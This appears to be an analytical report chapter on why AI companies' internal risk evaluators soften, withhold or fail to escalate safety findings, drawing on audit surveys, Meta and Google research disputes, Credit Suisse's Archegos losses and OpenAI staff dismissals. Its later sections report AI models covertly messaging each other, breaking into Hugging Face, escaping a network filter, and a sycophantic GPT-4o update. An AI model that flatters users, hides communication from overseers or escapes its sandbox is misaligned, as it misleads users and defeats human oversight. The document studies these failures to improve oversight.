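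A short early report on what went right is a sensible format because it can come out quickly while slower work on deeper problems continues. But readers who see only that report will think the response went well. A launch file has the same weakness if its summary covers the tests a model passed and an appendix holds the doubts. The summary template has no place for worrying sentences, so the author may never have to delete one.

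Outsiders with their own evidence forced the correction. Mike Howell, a former lawyer for the House Oversight Committee, described the episode in The Daily Signal's *Retraction of 13 ‘Glowing’ Disaster Reports Throws Light on Dysfunction of Bureaucracy*. The committee's staff had looked into the Louisiana floods and found plenty of waste and fraud. When the IG then praised FEMA, they confronted the IG's office with their findings, and it withdrew that report and began to re-examine the others.

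Once an AI model is on sale, outside researchers can similarly check the company's claims by testing it themselves. To test a model used only internally, they need the company to give them access, and it may keep the right to redact what they publish.

### Orders from above

Leaks and retractions show that findings change, but not how often. Rittenberg and Miller's survey gives a rough idea. In it, 55% of North American audit chiefs said they had been ordered to omit or change an important finding. In a larger survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries, 23% said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding or report they believed to be valid, according to CFO. Another 11% preferred not to answer.

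In *Ethics and Pressure*, the report on the worldwide survey, Rittenberg added the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34%. This counts everyone who declined to answer as having received such an order, so the score is better read as an upper limit, at least if the other respondents were candid.

The gap between 23% and 55% probably has two causes. The larger, worldwide survey included junior auditors, and an executive who wants a finding changed is more likely to call the head of the department. It also asked only about findings the auditor believed to be valid, whereas some of the North American chiefs may have been counting orders to correct a real mistake.

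Pressure to change a report can continue after the final version has come out. One auditor quoted in *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’*, an Australian article in Accountants Daily, described such pressure from an executive.

An executive who gives such an order may be trying to protect the company rather than hide a personal failure. Miller's definition of political pressure on auditors includes attempts to manipulate a report to protect the organisation. A manager at an AI company might sincerely believe that an alarming sentence would leak, frighten customers and help a less careful competitor. A sincere manager may be harder to resist than a selfish one, because the evaluator also wants the company to do well.

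### Softening in advance

Staff who know which sentences will cause trouble can avoid an argument by leaving them out. One person quoted in Common Dreams' *Whistleblowers Expose USAID's Pervasive Hidden Failures* (2014) summed up the message at USAID's watchdog as "Don't make waves, don't report any problems." A written instruction to be non-disruptive, such as the one OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group, can have a similar but milder effect.

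Small changes add up when a finding passes through several people. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of danger at 40% but reports 30% out of caution. The analyst's manager cuts the figure by another quarter, and so does the group that advises the chief executive. The chief executive then reads a figure of about 17%. Nobody has cut more than ten percentage points, and each could defend the change as ordinary caution about an uncertain number.

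People exaggerate findings as well as soften them, and this mixture is harder for leaders to correct than a consistent slant, which they could learn to reverse. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) considered both directions. Suppose some analysts halve their estimates to avoid a fight and others double theirs to get attention. A reported 20% could then mean 40% or 10%, and the chief executive can't tell which without knowing the analyst.

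Sometimes the author holds back the whole report. USAID's watchdog was in this position again in 2025. The Trump administration fired its head, Paul Martin, a day after he issued a critical report on cuts to foreign aid, and SAN's *Watchdog group may not release reports on USAID cuts* reported that the office then held back other critical reports because it feared retaliation. A staff member told the Daily Herald that colleagues who had gathered urgent information for one audit felt betrayed when Washington shelved it. The office's spokeswoman wouldn't answer questions on the record, but said it continued to pursue "aggressive, independent oversight".

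### When companies review their own research

Technology companies have had similar disputes about research on their own products. In 2020 Google began requiring its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying sensitive topics, such as face analysis and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

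One of the papers was about AI that chooses what people see on services such as YouTube. A draft listed concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and the published version did not include that passage. The manager added that this didn't mean the authors should "hide from the real challenges". Taken at face value, the instruction concerned only tone. But if a paper's main contribution is a list of dangers, its authors may struggle to make the tone positive without cutting the list.

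Google said on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. It later promised to change its research oversight. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* described a recorded staff meeting at which research executives said that they were trying to regain trust and that teams were already testing a new questionnaire.

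The dispute at Meta is a closer match for a risk unit because it concerned internal reports as well as published papers. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about their work on the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets. They traced the dispute to 2021, when another former employee, Frances Haugen, gave Congress evidence that Meta's products harmed teenagers' mental health. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn wrote that Meta then assigned lawyers to researchers in sensitive areas and required the researchers to submit their plans, data and reports for approval. He wrote that reviewers softened statements, edited claims supported by evidence and sometimes erased findings.

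In *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's published transcript, Sattizahn gives senators the example of a lawyer who opened a finished report with him and told him which slides and lines to remove. Researchers had to delete their underlying data within 90 days, so a deleted slide could have been the last record of a finding.

In one of Sattizahn's studies, 44% of people who used Meta's headsets reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. He wrote that Meta also told him to present such harm as a problem of the whole industry and not to name Meta. That wording gives no particular company a reason to act. It also goes beyond the evidence, because a survey of Meta's users can't show what happens on other companies' headsets.

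Six current and former researchers made allegations of this kind, and AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported that the lawyers could sometimes veto research. The researchers could only escalate their worries about a product, and if the report is right, the lawyers could also stop their research.

Meta denied the allegations. In *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Serino quotes a spokesperson who called them "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company also pointed to more than 180 studies it had carried out, including some on harm to young people. Those studies are good evidence that the research continued, but they don't show whether lawyers altered the results.

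The two witnesses testified under oath and submitted documents, though Sattizahn may have a grievance, because Meta dismissed him some months after he raised concerns about children's privacy. He also told the senators that the company's deference to lawyers was "pure Meta" and that he knew of no other technology company with the same deference. His testimony is therefore weak evidence about AI companies in general, even if it is accurate.

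OpenAI faced a milder accusation in December 2025. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people who claimed that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between careful research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

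OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered harms as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes, and that it should build solutions as well as publish research.

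The memo makes a reasonable point about what a company owes the public, but it also gives researchers a reason to hold back a worrying result until someone has a remedy to publish with it. This would be a bad habit for a risk unit, because leaders most need early warning of the dangers nobody knows how to fix.

The Wired story rests mostly on anonymous sources, and no one has published a draft to compare with a final version. Like the Google case, it concerns research meant for the public. A unit may well write more bluntly to its chief executive than its employer would allow in a journal, as long as it trusts that the memo will stay inside the company.

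### What a written warning can cost

Lawyers have reason to worry about internal reports. If a product harms someone, a dated report can prove in court that the company knew of the danger. Sattizahn testified that Meta's lawyers told him dozens of times that some data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that the company knew about the harm.

A hypothetical case shows when this worry is strongest. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing harm. If harm occurred, the company would pay $20 million if its files contained no warning, and $100 million if they showed that it knew about the flaw.

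| Inside the company | Chance of harm | Payment after harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes a warning | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Staff write a warning and leaders ignore it | 5% | $100 million | $5 million |
| Staff write a warning and leaders fix the flaw | 0% | None | $0 |

On these numbers, written warnings save the company money only if its leaders act on more than four in five of them. A company that acts on fewer has a financial reason to keep warnings out of its files, so the unit with the least influence may also face the most pressure to write nothing down. This incentive would disappear if courts punished a company that had avoided finding out about a problem as severely as one that knew.

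A written warning protects the evaluator who sent it, so a lawyer's advice to give warnings by phone instead may protect the company but leave the evaluator less protected.

A company can try to keep a written warning out of court by involving a lawyer. Attorney–client privilege allows it to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers when their purpose is legal advice. At the Senate hearing, both witnesses confirmed that Meta had suggested two ways to make sensitive research less risky. Researchers could involve lawyers so that privilege would apply, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

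Courts have disagreed about how well this works. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over documents about its research on teenagers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reported that she found Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. Privilege doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and Williams ruled that this exception applied. Meta disagreed, and Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quoted the company as saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

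According to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026), a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about certain Meta research documents in January 2026. The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's ruling in place that July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had asked the court to reverse the ruling, reported that the judges held only that it was not a "clear and indisputable error", which falls well short of endorsing it.

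Privilege also has limits that don't depend on fraud. At a trial in August 2026, another judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, objected to redactions in a 2023 chat among Meta staff. In her view, the hidden passages contained business advice from lawyers, which privilege doesn't protect (MLex, 2026). Meta's lawyer protested vigorously.

Copying a lawyer into every report doesn't guarantee secrecy, but it does mean the risk unit will have fewer readers, because a company that wants to keep a document privileged has to restrict who sees it. Sattizahn said that research Meta considered risky ended up in closed-off areas, where he could no longer share safety data with colleagues on other teams. At an AI company, the engineers who could fix a weakness might never read the report that describes it.

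### Federal demands for safety documents

These questions became pressing for AI companies in October 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

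A deception case against a company can rest on the difference between what it told its customers and what its staff knew. If an advertisement calls a model safe but an evaluator has written that the model may have crossed a threshold, investigators can compare the two statements.

Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also reported that Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

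Nobody has shown that the demands have changed what evaluators at either company write, and they could make the records either more guarded or more complete. The companies now know that outsiders may read their safety files, which gives their lawyers a reason to want fewer blunt sentences. But a company that can produce a record of the test, the doubt it raised and the response is in a better position than one that can produce only a reassuring summary.

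The companies' own promises also limit how much they can leave unwritten. OpenAI, for example, has promised to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable. But the companies still choose the wording, so an analyst can give the chief executive a number by phone and put something vaguer in the file.

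## When staff say nothing

An evaluator may leave a finding out of the launch file and never mention it to anyone, either because they fear they will suffer for speaking up or because they expect it to change nothing.

Both reasons appear in the government cases. The alleged punishment of auditors at USAID's watchdog would have given their colleagues reason to be afraid. The Federal Reserve's examiners gave up on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank because they thought it would be futile.

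### How the two reasons combine

The earlier arithmetic for flagging can include the fear of losing a job. As before, averting the harm is worth 20 to the evaluator, the ordinary trouble of flagging subtracts 1, and silence carries no penalty. Suppose losing the job would subtract 40. The table gives the chance of real danger above which the evaluator speaks up.

| Chance that flagging leads to dismissal | Leaders act on every warning | Leaders act on one warning in four |
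|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 15% | 60% |
| 10% | 25% | Never |

An analyst who privately puts the danger at 40% would report it despite a 10% risk of dismissal if leaders acted on every warning. The analyst would also report it if leaders ignored three warnings in four but speaking up were safe. But when leaders ignore that many warnings, even a 5% risk of dismissal is enough to keep the analyst silent, because it raises the threshold for reporting to 60%. Removing the fear of dismissal would lower the threshold to 20%, and acting on every warning would lower it to 15%, so either change would be enough for the analyst to report.

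Staff who wrongly think that people lose their jobs for raising concerns will keep quiet just as if it were true. An anonymous survey that asks only whether staff feel able to speak up can't distinguish fear of punishment from a belief that the finding would be ignored, so it should also ask what they think would happen to them and to the finding.

Staff who expect a catastrophe are more likely to report their concerns. If averting the harm is worth 200 to an evaluator instead of 20, they will report any danger they consider more than 10% likely, even if their leaders are inattentive and reporting carries a 10% risk of dismissal. The most alarmed staff will therefore tend to keep reporting even when those with moderate views do not. This is unfortunate, because a chief executive who suspects the unit of alarmism would probably find the moderate staff more convincing.

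### Why reporting to the board may not help

Having the risk unit report to the board might help, because directors don't run the launch and may be more willing to delay it. But it might also discourage staff from reporting, because taking a finding to the board is a bigger step than mentioning it to the chief executive. The chief executive may see going to the board as an accusation, and the evaluator may have to defend an uncertain estimate in a formal meeting, in front of people who can affect their career.

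Suppose the chief executive acts on one warning in four but would never punish anyone for raising one privately. The evaluator reports any danger they consider more than 20% likely. The board acts on half of the warnings it receives, but the evaluator thinks that going to the board carries a 5% risk of dismissal. The evaluator therefore reports to the board only dangers they consider more than 30% likely, so the board receives fewer warnings than the chief executive did, even though it is twice as likely to act on them.

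If the evaluator could report to the board without that risk, the threshold would fall to 10%. Reporting to the board therefore helps only if the company also protects the person who reports. Giving the board control over hiring and firing the unit's head would protect the head, but not necessarily the analysts, whose jobs may still depend on the head or other managers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

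A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether staff have reason to be afraid. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

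OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". They denied this in a four-page letter published on 8 October. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cited TechCrunch.

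According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company called the violations a significant breach of trust and said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | No | Yes, in a pattern of several violations |
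| Did the company dismiss them over safety concerns? | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | No |
| Did contact with METR play a part? | Korbak says the company told him so | It has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| Are colleagues now afraid to speak? | Yes | It says it does not punish staff for raising concerns |

Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

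Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not.

Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra, then OpenAI's latest model, to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

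Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, or that two of them had helped investigate one of its most embarrassing failures. The dispute is over whether they broke its policies and, if so, whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a number of violations but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check its claim.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Balesni could have removed every detail he thought sensitive and still have skipped a required approval. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but he could have done it in a way the rules didn't allow. Even a real breach wouldn't settle OpenAI's motive, because a company can enforce a rule against people it finds troublesome and overlook the same conduct in others. To rule that out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who didn't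 work on safety.

### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

The letter argues that the company's communications about the dismissals "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The authors had left the company and had an interest in showing that it had treated them badly. But they had recently worked with the people they described, and frightened staff are unlikely to come forward to confirm that they are afraid.

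Forlini reported continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, so the dismissals had not silenced them completely. But complaining to a colleague about a dismissal is much safer than flagging a test result that could delay a launch. Members of a risk unit could therefore argue freely among themselves and still be guarded in what they report to management.

OpenAI's statement praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). If the company is right about the misconduct, colleagues have nothing to fear from disagreeing with their managers. But they may still become more cautious if they don't know which rule the three broke. An evaluator who knows only that three respected colleagues lost their jobs over "sensitive information" may avoid METR altogether. If the evaluator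 knew that sending METR a certain type of file without approval leads to dismissal, they could avoid doing that and carry on as before.

This uncertainty affects safety staff more than most, because they handle sensitive information every day. An evaluator who explains a model's weakness to an outside expert has to reveal something about the model. If the rules are vague or managers enforce them unevenly, almost any useful conversation could later look like a breach.

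OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. It could still reduce the uncertainty by telling staff which contacts with outside evaluators need approval, who approves them and how quickly. Clearer rules wouldn't help much if Balesni is right about the motive, because managers who want to remove a critic can usually find another reason.

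The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In November it announced agreements with METR and three others, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The work with METR continued, but the agreements don't show whether OpenAI's staff now speak to METR as freely as Korbak did.

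### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he had spent three years at the two companies, but only the last four months at Anthropic.

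Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a test result, although the press called him a whistleblower. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His case is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic has suppressed a finding, and is more useful as evidence of what staff were already telling each other.

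Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarised a New York Times report on the reaction inside Anthropic. One employee commented in an internal chat that staff had all been saying the same thing, and the only difference was that it was now public. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described private dinners and encrypted chats where AI workers organised efforts to raise awareness of the risks. Some had urged senior executives to pause development.

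These people spoke to colleagues they trusted, and some spoke to their leaders, but the public heard little of it. A chief executive could also have heard little if the conversation stayed in private chats. An evaluator may feel that the unit has thoroughly discussed a danger even though nobody has flagged it.

Days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The executives had other reasons to reconsider, including incidents that summer in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, so the timing doesn't show that public warnings work better than internal ones. Staff who believe the posts made the difference will still be more tempted to go public next time.

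### Testimony in New York

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The hearing lasted about ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon told the council he thought humanity would probably lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He and recently departed employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies.

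Anthropic did not immediately comment when Coxon resigned. Its representative at the hearing appeared on a panel with staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Company representatives were open to some of the council's proposals. They told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety. These general assurances didn't address Coxon's claim that competition would eventually force companies to skip steps in oversight.

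Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know", and did not think it mattered whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%. That answer is not necessarily evasive, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be alarming. But some researchers are willing to give a figure in public, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

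### Who can afford to speak

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he told Mills he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, so it's hard to see how his posts benefited him financially.

Few employees would give up that much, and many have a reason to wait. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. If staff commonly wait for their shares, the timing of public warnings will partly depend on vesting dates. An evaluator who becomes worried in January but whose shares vest in June may say nothing publicly until the summer, and the company may release the model before then. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave staff with equity another reason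 not to cause alarm.

Some employees who stay speak publicly despite the financial incentive to keep quiet. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Such blunt criticism from a senior employee is evidence against the idea that everyone at Anthropic is afraid to speak.

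But giving an opinion about the future of AI is much easier than disclosing a finding about a particular model. Hubinger could give his estimate without revealing a confidential test or asking Anthropic to delay a launch. An evaluator worried about the biology results in the opening example couldn't explain the problem publicly without describing the written test, the volunteer trial or the model's abilities. A company could treat that as a breach of its information rules even if it tolerates much more frightening predictions from the same person. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but with the launch three days away, the evaluator would have to judge whether they covered this one before making it.

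## What leaders do with a warning, and what the unit learns from it

An evaluator who reports a danger soon sees how leaders respond, and their response affects what the evaluator reports next time. Leaders can respond in roughly five ways. In the launch example, suppose the unit asks on Monday for the two-week trial.

| Response | What happens | What the unit may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The chief executive postpones the launch | Honest doubt is enough to get a delay |
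| Ask for more evidence | The chief executive wants something firmer by Wednesday | Ambiguous results aren't worth raising |
| Accept the risk on record | The chief executive launches and signs a note explaining why | Someone read the warning and now answers for the risk |
| Let it lapse | Nobody replies, and the model launches | Warnings get lost, so shout louder or stop bothering |
| Override without a reason | The chief executive rejects the advice and launches | This leader won't delay a launch, at least for evidence like this |

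If the unit advised against the launch, a leader who accepts the risk on record is also overriding the unit, but leaves a signed record of the reason. A request for more evidence gives the unit the delay it wanted if the launch waits for that evidence, but is close to a refusal if the launch goes ahead anyway.

The earlier arithmetic shows how quickly a unit can become discouraged. Suppose it at first expects leaders to act on half of its warnings, and is about as confident of this as if it had seen them act on two out of four. It then flags any danger it considers more than 10% likely. If leaders don't act on its next four warnings, the combined record is two out of eight, so the unit expects them to act on a quarter of its warnings and flags only dangers above 20%. If a more attentive chief executive takes over, the unit will be slow to notice, because it no longer sends the warnings about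 less likely dangers that would show the difference.

### A year of broken limits at Credit Suisse

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The firm's findings, based on more than 80 interviews, appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

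Archegos used contracts called swaps to bet on shares without owning them. If the shares fell, Archegos owed the bank money, so the bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so as the shares rose, it covered a smaller part of the bet.

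Two groups of risk staff watched Archegos. A first-line team inside the business set the margin, and an independent second-line team, Credit Risk Management, set limits on how much the bank could lose. One limit capped the estimated loss from an Archegos default at $20 million, but by August 2020 the estimate was almost $530 million. Another capped the estimated loss in a market crash at $250 million, and in July that estimate reached $828 million.

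Staff had an excuse for discounting the first measure, because the bank had changed how it calculated it in January 2020 and both teams doubted the new figures for every client. For the second measure, the business proposed replacing the "Severe Equity Crash" test with a milder one called "Bad Week", and the credit risk team agreed. Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit on the milder test.

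The credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the first-line team was short of reliable staff and that "the team is run by a salesperson". The team's new head had previously covered Archegos in a sales and marketing role. The supervisor agreed that the team wasn't managing the risk adequately, but when the two followed up, the team assured them it was making progress.

After losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite, in March 2020, the bank also set up a monthly committee of senior executives to examine risky clients. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, at the credit risk team's request. It set no deadline for ending the breaches and didn't discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

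### From $3 billion to $250 million

In the last two months, people at the bank proposed very different amounts of extra margin.

| Extra margin | Who proposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | The credit risk team | The business refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" |
| $750 million | The business | Archegos agreed to $500 million, mostly money the bank already held |
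| $3 billion | Software engineers, applying the rules for Archegos's other account | The first-line head asked for gentler rules |
| About $1.3 billion | A first-line analyst, using gentler rules | The bank sent Archegos the proposal, and Archegos ignored it |
| $250 million | The committee, as a fallback if Archegos stalled | Archegos defaulted less than three weeks later |

The investigators found no evidence that the first-line head told the credit risk team about the $3 billion figure. If the team never saw it, its request for $1 billion may have looked bold even though it was only a third of what the bank's existing rules would have required.

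Credit Suisse's second line had more power than most AI risk units. It set the limits, and by late February 2021 the bank's staff had instructions not to pay Archegos without approval from both the business and the risk function, so risk effectively had to co-sign each payment. Between 11 and 19 March, while Archegos was ignoring the margin proposal, both teams approved $2.4 billion in payments to it. The credit risk team had recently downgraded Archegos's credit rating while recommending a higher limit on its potential losses.

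By the previous autumn the team was already making the business's case. It supported a temporary increase in one limit and warned that a sudden rise in margin could cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". The team may have believed this, but it had also spent months asking for changes and receiving promises, and it may have learned to ask for what the business would accept.

No top executive overrode the warnings, because the warnings had not reached them. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before the bank declared it in default. The investigators answered to a committee of the bank's own directors, so their account is probably more reliable on what the staff did than on the board's part in the failure.

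### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some of the company's expert testers felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

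The testers were uneasy about the model, but it had generally done well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the testers hadn't named it as the problem. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company considered holding back the update on the testers' impressions alone but decided to launch. It started withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

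Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the testers. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, was more sympathetic. It estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and noted that odd models are common and that relying on personal impressions "feels risky".

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even when the only evidence is an impression and the user trials look good. These testers were model designers rather than a risk unit, but the promise gives anyone with a worry they can't yet measure a reason to report it early. They will keep doing so only if OpenAI sometimes stops a launch over such a worry, and OpenAI still decides which worries are serious enough.

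### Signals that never met

Different groups of staff separately saw early signs of OpenAI's largest safety failure of 2026. In May, models in training found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. OpenAI hadn't enabled messaging or internet access in many of the training tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month.

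On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to models using the message board to move through the network and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the models' activity crashed the software store. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

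The models soon rebuilt the board. Over the following days, while looking for answers to a difficult cybersecurity test, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July.

Stronger formal authority might not have helped here, because the on-call staff seem to have been free to stop the evaluation and chose not to. They might have chosen differently if they had connected the alert with what another team had seen a month earlier. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

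OpenAI described its own lapse in two ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that Axios quoted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary for the public it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission that the company ought to have responded earlier.

### Two pauses in two months

Within weeks, OpenAI's leaders acted on much less certain evidence. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. In the launch example, "cannot rule out" was the wording more likely to make a chief executive ask questions, and at OpenAI it was enough to stop some of the work.

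OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the tighter security. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

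OpenAI stressed that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). That may be true, so its evaluators could conclude either that leaders will stop work over an honest doubt, or only that leaders will do so in the month after a public embarrassment.

OpenAI's competitors didn't have to share the burden of pausing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Leaders who have borne the burden of a pause while others carried on may be harder to persuade next time, even if they think the first pause was right.

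On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped its restrictions while training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. The company planned to keep the pause until it had confirmed the fix and tested its systems further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

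In the incident report that IANS quoted, OpenAI gave its reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." That assumption had proved false, so nobody needed to show how much harm the model could have done. A risk unit could use the same method before a launch. If leaders agree in advance which assumptions the launch depends on, an evaluator can make a much simpler case by disproving one of them than by arguing about probabilities.

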